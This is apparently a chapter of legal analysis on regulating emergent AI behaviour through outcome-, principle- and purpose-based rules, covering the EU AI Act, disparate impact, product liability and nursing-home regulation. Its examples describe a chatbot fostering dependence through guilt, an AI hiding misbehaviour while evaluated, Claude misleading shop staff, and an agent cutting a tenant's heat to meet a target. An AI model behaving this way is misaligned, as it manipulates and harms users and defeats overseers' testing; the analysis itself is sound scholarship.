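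The test would also amount to the order that Breyer thought a court could not give, since a seller can be sure of passing only by pricing as if its competitors would not react. Many human sellers who lawfully avoid price wars would fail it. A legislature that adopted the test for software alone would have to explain why a station owner may watch a competitor's sign across the road and keep prices high, but the owner's program may not. The legislature could reply that a program can keep a complete record of its prices and sales and easily try out other prices, which few station owners do by hand.

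## Rules that forbid a result

The regret audit examines a seller's prices without examining how its program chose them. Legislators can treat other harms the same way with a rule that forbids the result. This avoids premise 1, because the drafters only have to describe the harm, and new kinds of harm appear much less often than new ways of causing familiar ones. For example, Calo imagined a car that taught itself to run its engine at night, but deaths from carbon monoxide in garages had long been a known harm. The rule also avoids premise 2 if it has no mental element and names in advance who is responsible for the result, such as the manufacturer or the employer. A court then doesn't have to decide whether the software or a person did the act.

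Somebody still has to decide how much harm is too much, measure it and trace it to a particular system.

### "With the objective, or the effect"

The first entry in the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation and depends partly on results. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

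1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
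4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this as a fifth condition.

The European Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour, but legislators added "or the effect" during negotiations. The Commission now reads the ban as applying even when systems manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It says a system may learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, or because manipulating people earns it better ratings from the humans who score its answers. In both cases the manipulation is emergent, so on this reading the EU already has a ban that deliberately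 covers behaviour nobody specified.

The word "purposefully" in the second condition weakens this reading. If it refers to a human purpose, a regulator must still prove intent, and the words "or the effect" make little difference for manipulative techniques. The Commission avoids this by defining such techniques as those designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. The system itself can therefore have the purpose, much as a trading program can have its own intention under Ward and colleagues' definition. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, instead connects "purposefully" to the product's intended use. That seems less workable, since no company describes its product as intended for manipulation, and the Commission distinguishes a manipulative objective from the intended purpose that a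 company declares.

The Commission's reading makes better sense of the whole sentence, but a court might reject it. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission also says that courts and regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. A company could cite that advice to support the human reading of "purposefully".

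### A companion chatbot that fosters dependence

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot that it trained by rewarding every extra minute of conversation. Nobody tells the chatbot to make users dependent on it. It learns to say it is hurt when they say goodnight and to suggest that their friends don't really understand them, and some users stop seeing those friends.

This is plausible. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* includes emotional dependence among the harms that journalists and researchers have begun to document. BEUC lists guilt, neediness and fear of missing out among the techniques described in earlier reports about companion apps.

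The company clearly meets the first condition by selling the chatbot. On the second, it might argue that the manipulation was "merely incidental", which the Commission accepts as an excuse if the company also took appropriate measures to prevent likely harm. But manipulation is hard to call incidental when the training rewarded it. A regulator could also avoid the dispute about "purposefully" by arguing that the chatbot is deceptive, because it claims to have feelings that it probably lacks. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, which includes cases where people know about the deception but cannot resist it.

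The third condition requires a distorted decision. A user who talks for a few minutes longer each night may never make one big decision, but the Commission says a system need only be capable of impairing informed choice, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. The regulator would still have to distinguish such a user from someone who simply enjoys the conversation.

Significant harm is the hardest condition. The Commission describes two companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, so it could break the ban. The other is designed to be humanlike and keeps users more engaged, but it is outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The chatbot here might resemble the permitted app in its first month and the harmful one a year later. BEUC objects that this threshold permits some manipulation. That is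 true, but without a threshold the ban would also cover a language-learning app that sends sad messages to people who skip a lesson. EU consumer law has no such threshold and can deal with some of the milder cases.

The threshold also makes small harms to many people hard to address. If the chatbot makes a million users lose half an hour of sleep a night, the total damage is large, but perhaps no single user has suffered significant harm. The Commission says the number of people affected is relevant, but also that the individual effects must be significant in every case.

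Causation is also hard to prove, because lonely people are more likely to choose a companion chatbot. A high rate of depression among its users is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control, such as events in a user's personal life. The neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people doesn't help much either, because it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the Commission says loneliness alone does not qualify.

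BEUC's report describes an attempt to gather evidence from outside the companies. Its researchers invented three vulnerable users and had each talk to a different app (Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI) in sessions of about half an hour over six weeks. Such a test can document the techniques an app uses, but it cannot establish harm, because an invented user cannot become depressed. Giving each app a different user also makes the apps hard to compare. The best evidence would be the companies' own records of how real users behave over months.

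In its May 2026 review of the prohibitions, the European Commission said that the existing bans could cover the most harmful chatbots and addictive designs, and it promised to monitor companion apps closely. National authorities gained the power to enforce the bans only in August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement.

### Discrimination without intent

American employment law has a much older outcome-based rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by using a hiring requirement that looks neutral but excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, if the requirement is not adequately related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Act in 1991.

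The rule suits emergent behaviour well. A company might train a program to select applicants who resemble its past successful employees, and the program might learn to favour hobbies or phrases that are more common among men. The rejected women can start their case by comparing the rates at which the program selects men and women. They don't have to prove that anybody intended the result or understood how it happened.

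Federal guidelines from 1978 provide a simple test, known as the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = selection rate of the less successful group ÷ selection rate of the more successful group

Suppose the program passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. The guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. With the men's rate at 60%, the women's would have to be at least 48% to reach that threshold.

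The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. If the program passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. With the same pass rates and 100 applicants in each group, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The guidelines therefore allow for small samples, and courts usually consider statistical significance as well.

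A low ratio is only the start of a disparate impact case. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarises the traditional steps. The applicants show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity, and the employer may reply that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. An opaque program makes the specific practice hard to isolate, but the 1991 law lets applicants challenge the whole decision process if they show that its parts cannot be separated.

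The federal government has been abandoning this rule since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment provisions, stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints that autumn. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. In the Office's view, the law forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and an employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any program that predicts job performance better than chance could pass that test.

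Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also cut back the doctrine. In October, the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A proposal from July may matter even more for AI. According to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, the EEOC voted to publish a plan to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces. Without such data, it is much harder to notice a disparity that nobody intended.

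The doctrine remains in the statute, however, the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and private lawsuits continue. In May 2025, a federal court in California let applicants over 40 proceed together against Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers. They claimed that the software's recommendations had a disparate impact on older people. Some states have their own rules. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers.

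The Office of Legal Counsel's version of the rule would bring back premise 2. The office's lawyers argue that liability for effects alone pushes employers to decide by race to reach the right numbers. That objection is reasonable when an employer adjusts its results to reach a ratio, but much weaker when an employer replaces a biased program with one that predicts performance equally well and rejects fewer women.

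### "The algorithm did it"

European data protection law also imposes duties to achieve outcomes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, called the controller, must process it lawfully and fairly and be able to demonstrate that it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy does not release the controller from these duties. On this view, choosing to use the system is itself a decision about how to process data, so whatever the system then does is part of the controller's decision.

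They give three cases in which regulators took this position:

| Case | What the system did | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Included personal data in its answers | Italy's regulator temporarily banned the service |
| Clearview AI, 2021–2022 | Collected over three billion images of faces from the internet | French, British, Italian and Greek regulators held the company responsible |
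| Dutch tax authority | Marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters | The Dutch regulator rejected the defence that no human had chosen to discriminate |

The Dutch case did by far the most damage. The tax authority ordered families to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, which pushed many into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that it had simply understood its model poorly. The regulator replied that anyone who deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for it, and a parliamentary inquiry agreed.

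These cases are good evidence that "the algorithm did it" fails as a defence, but two of them are weak tests of emergent behaviour. Clearview built its software to collect faces, and the Dutch regulator found that officials had fed applicants' nationality into the risk model. ChatGPT is a better test, because nobody at OpenAI had specified which people it would make claims about. Italy lifted its ban after about a month, once OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and ways to object or request deletion. OpenAI said at the time that it was technically unable to correct false statements about people. The regulator therefore let the service return before OpenAI could guarantee the outcome the law requires.

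### The Product Liability Directive

A court can also enforce an outcome-based rule by making companies compensate their victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles an old dispute by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

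The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

When judging this, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It would be hard to reject premise 2 more directly. A manufacturer has several defences, but continued learning and software updates limit some of them:

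| Defence | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market | Fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific and technical knowledge | Knowledge counts for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and member states may exclude the defence for some products |
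| The manufacturer never placed the product on the market or put it into service | May protect a developer whose model causes harm during internal tests |
| The defect results from complying with legal requirements | Rarely relevant to emergent behaviour |

If the maker of Calo's hybrid car sold it in the EU, the relatives would probably win their case against the maker, because a car that fills a closed garage with exhaust fumes is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but engineers have long known what a petrol engine does in a closed garage, and a simulation of an unplugged car might well have revealed that this one would run its engine there. The American tort professor feared a worse result for the relatives.

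The directive also helps people who cannot examine how a product works. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

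A user of the companion chatbot could therefore ask for the company's tests and its records of how the training rewarded engagement. To receive compensation, though, the user would need "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, which should include clinical depression but would not include a year of neglected friendships.

The directive leaves out many other victims. Only natural persons can claim, so Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI, and the loss of property used exclusively for work doesn't count. If a biased program rejected a woman's application, she could not claim either, because the directive doesn't count discrimination as damage.

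The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. The intrusions by AI agents have revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law. He says that people and European businesses lack full protection when large companies run experiments that can cause harm.

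### Proof that fails case by case

The new presumptions may not help when an AI system makes a common harm slightly more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people use the companion chatbot and 150 of them become depressed. Without the chatbot, 100 of them would have become depressed anyway. If nothing else distinguishes the 150, then for each of them:

probability that the chatbot caused the depression = (150 − 100) ÷ 150 = 33%

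A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject all 150 claims, even though the chatbot caused 50 of the illnesses. Claimants would win only if the chatbot more than doubled the number of cases. The directive's presumption for complex products may not change this, since it still requires a causal link to be likely.

A regulator with figures for the whole group could detect the extra 50 cases. This is an advantage of public rules such as Article 5(1)(a), which require harm to be reasonably likely and don't require proof of who suffered it. But the regulator needs to know how many users would have become depressed without the chatbot, which might take an experiment that gives the chatbot to some people and not others. The company can run such an experiment far more easily than anyone else.

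### Losses that nobody can pay for

Liability compensates people for damage and can also prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that this reason weakens when an accident could cost more than the company owns.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and its developer could remove the risk by spending $50 million. The expected damage is 1% × $10 billion = $100 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But a developer worth only $1 billion cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is 1% × $1 billion = $10 million, so it saves $40 million on average by doing nothing.

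Legislators could require developers to buy insurance, as most countries require of drivers. The insurer would then have a reason to demand the precaution or charge for the risk. But somebody has to estimate the 1%. Insurers can do this for cars because they have records of millions of accidents, but they have no such records for behaviour that has never happened. Money would also be a poor remedy for deaths on a large scale, even if the developer could pay.

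A rule can also let a regulator act before any damage occurs, as Article 5(1)(a) does when significant harm is reasonably likely. The regulator then has to predict what the system will do. Part of premise 1 therefore applies here too, because a regulator that could not have described a behaviour in advance will often be unable to say that its effects are likely.

### Measures that companies can game or nobody can check

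Limits on car emissions are outcome-based rules, since they cap pollution and let manufacturers choose how to meet the cap. For years regulators checked compliance mainly in laboratories. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their emission controls fully only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them.

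A ban on specified conduct helped to enforce the outcome-based rule. American and European law also prohibited "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving, so prosecutors didn't have to argue that a car had failed an official test it had passed. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a trained system could learn to cheat by itself. In its guidelines on manipulation, the European Commission describes an AI system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it and stops its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. The Commission considers this a deceptive technique, which the Act may prohibit if significant harm is reasonably likely. Europe responded to the Volkswagen case by testing cars on the road as well as in the laboratory, which suggests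 that regulators should also measure AI systems in ordinary use.

An employer could also game the four-fifths rule by inviting extra women to interviews, so that its ratio rises above 0.80 at that stage, and then hiring the same people it would have hired anyway. Measuring actual hires would prevent this, although the employer could still discriminate in pay or promotion.

Regulators could state the required result in general terms instead of setting a precise target, but New Zealand's experience with housing is discouraging. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced many detailed construction rules with a performance-based code. Builders could use any method as long as the walls provided "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. Many chose new kinds of cladding without a gap for water to drain, often over untreated timber. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a new wall met the standard,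 and failures became clear only when the frames rotted years later. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. By then many developers had wound up their companies, so owners and local councils paid much of the cost.

"Adequate resistance" had no fixed measure, which made it hard to game but also hard to check. "Significant harm" from a chatbot is closer to the building code than to the emissions limit. A regulator can make it easier to check by counting something specific, such as how often a chatbot discourages a user from logging off. A developer could then train the chatbot to avoid the phrases that count as discouragement and keep its users talking in some other way.

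### From outcomes to due diligence

Even an outcome-based rule with a clear measure may be less strict in practice than on paper. Reed and colleagues studied data protection and British financial services, where a firm that fails to achieve a required outcome is in theory in breach whatever the reason. They found that regulators soften these duties by publishing guidance on how to comply and stating or implying, in their enforcement policies, that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to put things right for the future. In practice, firms must mainly set up systems to manage risk. Such systems can reduce failures but never eliminate them, so heavy penalties for an isolated failure are hard to justify.

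They conclude that the result is a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute. Italy's treatment of ChatGPT fits this, since OpenAI could resume its service after improving its procedures. The pattern is probably weaker in product liability, because an injured person who sues has no reason to be lenient and following a regulator's guidance is not in itself a defence. But courts have some room to soften the duty there too, because the test is what safety people are "entitled to expect".

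There is a good case for some leniency. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never manipulate anyone, and a regulator that fined every failure would in effect ban the technology. Regulators also want firms to report their own mistakes, which firms are unlikely to do if every report brings a fine. But leniency also gives firms some reason to avoid looking for problems. Reed and colleagues note that a firm that monitors its systems as little as possible can plausibly claim not to have known about a problem. That claim is no defence under an absolute duty, but it may work under a duty of due diligence, unless the regulator treats the lack of monitoring as a failure in itself.

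The Commission's guidelines soften Article 5(1)(a) in the same way before any regulator has had to enforce it. In one example, a well-being chatbot pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise, against its provider's wishes. The chatbot breaks the ban if it can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider "has not taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures". A provider that tested for such advice and tried to stop it might therefore escape a fine even if users were hurt.

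## Rules that turn on purpose

A rule can also depend on a purpose, either the rule's own or the purpose for which a thing was made. In Hart's park, a judge could exclude toy cars because they spoil the quiet that the vehicle ban was meant to protect. The park's managers could instead ban any device made to produce loud noise. A judge can apply a rule's purpose to emergent behaviour that nobody foresaw, but the purpose for which a machine was built may reveal very little about what it ends up doing.

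### Reading a rule by its aim

Purposive interpretation means reading a statute in light of its aim. A 1959 English law banned prostitutes from soliciting "in a street". The defendants in *Smith v Hughes* (1960) had attracted men's attention from balconies and windows, so they were arguably not in the street. The High Court upheld their convictions because Parliament had wanted people to be able to walk along a street without being solicited. The wording still limits how far a judge can go, since "in a street" can be stretched to cover a balcony but probably not a telephone call.

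Companies pay advisers to find arrangements that fit the wording of tax law but defeat its aim, so many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule that lets the authorities disregard an arrangement even if it complies with every specific rule. Australia's version, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, applies if someone entered into a scheme for the dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit. The test for this purpose is based on outward facts, such as the scheme's form, timing and results, so nobody has to prove what a person was thinking. A rule like this might cover a scheme that a company's tax software generated without being told to, although the purpose must still be that of a person who took part.

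This power is hard on taxpayers. *The Burden of Proof in Taxation Disputes* objects that when Australia's tax commissioner alleges fraud or evasion, the taxpayer must disprove it, and the commissioner need not offer any evidence. It makes the same objection to Part IVA.

Regulators can also enforce a broad principle directly. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has held British financial firms to a Consumer Duty, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. If an insurer's chatbot learned to talk customers out of cancelling policies they no longer needed, the FCA could act without writing a rule about chatbots. It might still struggle to decide whom to hold responsible. Reed and colleagues quote the FCA's own Mills Review of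 AI in retail finance, which warns of a gap between the results of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify a responsible party.

### Braithwaite's case for principles

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argues that principles can give people better notice of what the law forbids than detailed rules do, although the usual objection to principles is that they deny people fair notice. In *Making tax law more certain* (2003), he accepts that detailed rules work well when the regulated activity is simple and stable. Speed limits are an example. He thinks they work badly when the activity is complex and keeps changing. In tax, advisers can see what each precise rule doesn't cover and design schemes to fall outside it, and legislators respond with another precise rule. Eventually there are so many rules that it is hard to predict which one a court will apply.

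Braithwaite would keep the rules but have principles override them when the two conflict. The legislature would first enact a few binding, overarching principles, including one against avoidance. It would then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common kinds of transaction, and explain that each set illustrates how the principles apply. Taxpayers could follow the rules for ordinary transactions, but would have to ask whether an ingenious one defeats the principle.

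Pinder's *The Coherent Principles Approach to Tax Law Design* (2005), published by the Australian Treasury, attributes much of the complexity of tax law to drafters who treated technical rules as an end in themselves. It recommends stating the principles in the legislation and relying less on technical rules.

Braithwaite worries that judges will fall back into the habit of putting rules first. This had already happened in Australia, where the High Court in the 1970s read an earlier anti-avoidance rule so narrowly that Parliament replaced it with Part IVA in 1981.

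There is also a good argument for strict statutes. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, said in a speech that statutes can be strict and certain because Parliament has the authority to change them when circumstances change. That works if Parliament keeps up, but the EU took more than a year to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, even though it already knew about the harm.

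### The nursing-home research

Braithwaite's argument draws on measurements from nursing-home regulation. In 1987 Australia replaced its nursing-home regulations with 31 broad standards, such as respect for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". American inspectors typically checked more than a thousand federal and state regulations. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) report in *The Politics of Legalism* that they expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable and were embarrassed to describe them to American regulators.

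To test the standards, the research team sent an experienced nurse to 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On "homelike environment" they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes:

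| Place | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | Same visit | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the breaches |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | The second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Same time | Both teams cited 58% of the breaches |

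The two figures can't be compared directly, because the Australian one measures something different. Suppose two American inspectors check 1,000 rules and each cites ten breaches, five of which are the same. Together they have cited 15 rules, so their citations overlap by 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. But they gave the same answer on 990 of the 1,000 rules, or 99%. Overlap among citations is therefore a much stricter measure than agreement across all the rules. Timing also matters, since the American teams agreed far more when they visited together.

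Even so, Australia's advantage is probably real. The homes in the sample met only 18 of the 31 standards on average, so the two sides could not have agreed just by passing everything. They agreed about failures as often as about passes. Some evidence also comes from within the United States, where researchers in Wisconsin had pairs of professionals rate homes on just 11 criteria. Reliability was 0.78, but the ratings had almost no relationship to the number of breaches that government inspectors cited.

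Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched more than a hundred inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not remember a thousand rules. "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly," one said. Inspectors there tended to decide that something was wrong and then search for a rule to cite, so the number of citations depended on how hard they searched. More rules therefore gave them more discretion. Australian teams could discuss the evidence on all 31 standards and had to give the home their reasons.

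Detailed measures were also easier to game. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. And some rules made little sense in particular cases. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which broke the regulations. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them. He let it pass but warned the managers that another inspector might not.

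A regulated business needs to be able to predict what inspectors will decide, and agreement between inspectors doesn't quite show that it can. The best evidence on this comes from 410 directors of nursing who rated their own homes soon after an inspection and matched the inspectors' ratings 92% of the time. Some had probably heard the inspectors' views by then, which would have raised the figure. Almost all directors in the country had also taken a course on the standards, and critics told the researchers that inspectors in different states applied them differently. The standards seem to have worked because inspectors and managers shared a profession and talked to one another constantly. No comparable group yet exists for AI agents, so a regulator could not count on similar agreement about whether an agent had behaved "responsibly".

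### How principles undermine themselves

The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was for some years the best-known advocate of principles-based regulation. One of its cases closely resembles emergent behaviour. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes how five traders at Citigroup developed a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds. The bank then bought back €3.8 billion of them at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days, but they broke no rule, because nobody had imagined them. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took away nearly £10 million of profit for breaching two principles, which required due care and adequate risk management.

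A list of forbidden trades would have missed Citigroup's strategy. But its traders designed the strategy deliberately, and the FSA's principles did not impose strict liability. *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) points out that the FSA had to show that a firm was at fault in some way. If a trading program had discovered the same strategy by itself, the case would have depended on whether Citigroup had tested and supervised the program properly.

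Black also describes several ways principles can defeat their own purpose. A regulator may privately settle on a precise meaning for a general principle, so that firms face a detailed rule they cannot read. It may explain itself in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff fear they have missed something. Firms that are unsure what the regulator will accept often act cautiously and buy similar systems from the same consultants, which wastes the flexibility principles were meant to provide. The FCA published more than 100 pages of guidance on the Consumer Duty, which shows how quickly the detail returns.

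Firms stop taking principles seriously if the regulator rarely punishes anyone, but they demand detailed rules to protect themselves if it punishes every mistake. Black thinks the regulator can avoid both problems only if firms trust it to be predictable and it trusts firms to think honestly about what the principles require. Principles can help build that trust, but they work only if some of it already exists.

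The financial crisis destroyed much of it. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, needed emergency support in September 2007. According to Black's *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), the FSA was supposed to monitor the bank closely and continuously, but its monitoring was remote and irregular. Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told Parliament that regulators had checked that banks had proper procedures and left the business decisions to managers. He said politicians had pressed the FSA to be even less intrusive. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, concluded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

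The crisis is weaker evidence against principles than that remark suggests. Black notes that detailed rules did not do well either. She describes a programme the FSA was already running to make firms treat ordinary customers fairly. It rested on a single principle but was highly intrusive, requiring firms to demonstrate fairness at every stage from product design to complaint handling. The FSA did not supervise the big banks' trading this way, partly because politicians feared losing that business to other countries. Black suggests that the FSA was arguably not principles-based enough.

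The FSA kept its principles after the crisis but changed how it supervised firms. For example, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts in financial firms and rejected 25. The main lesson for AI is that a broad principle achieves little if the regulator cannot or will not question a company's judgement. Governments that worry about losing AI companies to other countries may press regulators to be lenient.

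### What a system is for

The EU AI Act uses purpose in the other sense, defining a system's "intended purpose" as the use its developer intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or is meant to be a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The EU has postponed the duties for the listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

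This works well for a program that selects job applicants, since employment is one of the eight areas. Its developer will have to assess risks, check the training data and make human oversight possible. These duties apply even though the program may learn to reject women without anyone intending it, because they depend on what the program is for. Knowing the purpose also helps everyone see where to look for harm. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system built for one task is much easier to test, because evaluators know the right answers and what kind of input to expect.

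A general-purpose model has no single task. The same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and find faults in code, and these uses raise different concerns. Wang, Selbst and colleagues conclude that the systems "lack a shared purpose" on which to base regulation. Emergent behaviour makes it even harder to base rules on purpose. When a model fine-tuned on insecure code advised people to electrocute themselves, the advice served nobody's purpose, and nobody could have predicted it from a statement of the model's purpose.

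The Act's drafters responded late in the negotiations by adding separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of such models must document them and give information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These rules therefore depend on how powerful a model is rather than what it is for.

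That is a sensible way to deal with dangers that exist wherever a model is used, such as skill at hacking, but it is much less useful for harms that depend on where someone uses it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues say that regulators like technical measures such as computing power because they are easy to define, but that they are poor guides to the harm a particular application might do. They would rather regulate uses and effects.

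AI agents don't fit either set of rules well. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user chooses, from the means, which the user leaves to the agent. Intended purpose covers the goal, but the harm often comes from the means. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. The purpose was harmless, but Claude sold metal cubes below cost, misled staff and offered to deliver goods in person. In a later version at the Wall Street Journal, the agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

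Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act works best for systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility. Agents often have none of these. Many are not high-risk under the Act, and its requirements for accuracy and human oversight suit even high-risk agents badly. The company that trained the model, the company that turned it into an agent and the company that uses the agent each know something the others don't. Regulators also lack the means to monitor agents continuously and intervene while they are running. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against misuse, but nobody is misusing an agent that picks harmful means to a lawful goal.

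### A tenant's heating

Suppose a property company in the EU rents out a flat above its offices and pays to heat the whole building. In January a manager tells an AI agent to cut the energy bill by 15%. The agent, which runs on a general-purpose model, can open and close every radiator valve, and nobody has given it any instructions about the flat. The flat uses a lot of heat, so the agent closes the valves there. The company meets its target, but the tenant spends a freezing weekend without heating and falls ill.

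The result depends on the kind of rule. All of the housing rules in this table are invented:

| Rule | Likely decision | How sure the company could have been |
|---|---|---|
| "No landlord may disconnect a tenant's heating", read literally | Doubtful, because the agent closed valves but disconnected nothing | Unsure |
| The same rule, read by its aim | Breach, because the tenant had no heating | Almost certain |
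| "Landlords must act to deliver good outcomes for tenants" | Breach if the company gave the agent control without reasonable safeguards | Almost certain that a freezing flat is a bad outcome, less sure which safeguards are reasonable |
| The AI Act's high-risk rules, based on intended purpose | Probably no breach, because an agent for saving money is not high-risk | Fairly sure |
| The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | No breach by the company, because the duties fall on the model's developer | Almost certain |

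The third rule borrows the language of the Consumer Duty, which covers only financial services and so would not protect this tenant. The answer under the fourth rule is slightly less clear. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of heating, but it places them under critical infrastructure, which probably excludes one company's radiators. If the company had bought the agent to keep the pipes from bursting, whether the use was high-risk would have been a harder question, though the tenant would have been just as cold.

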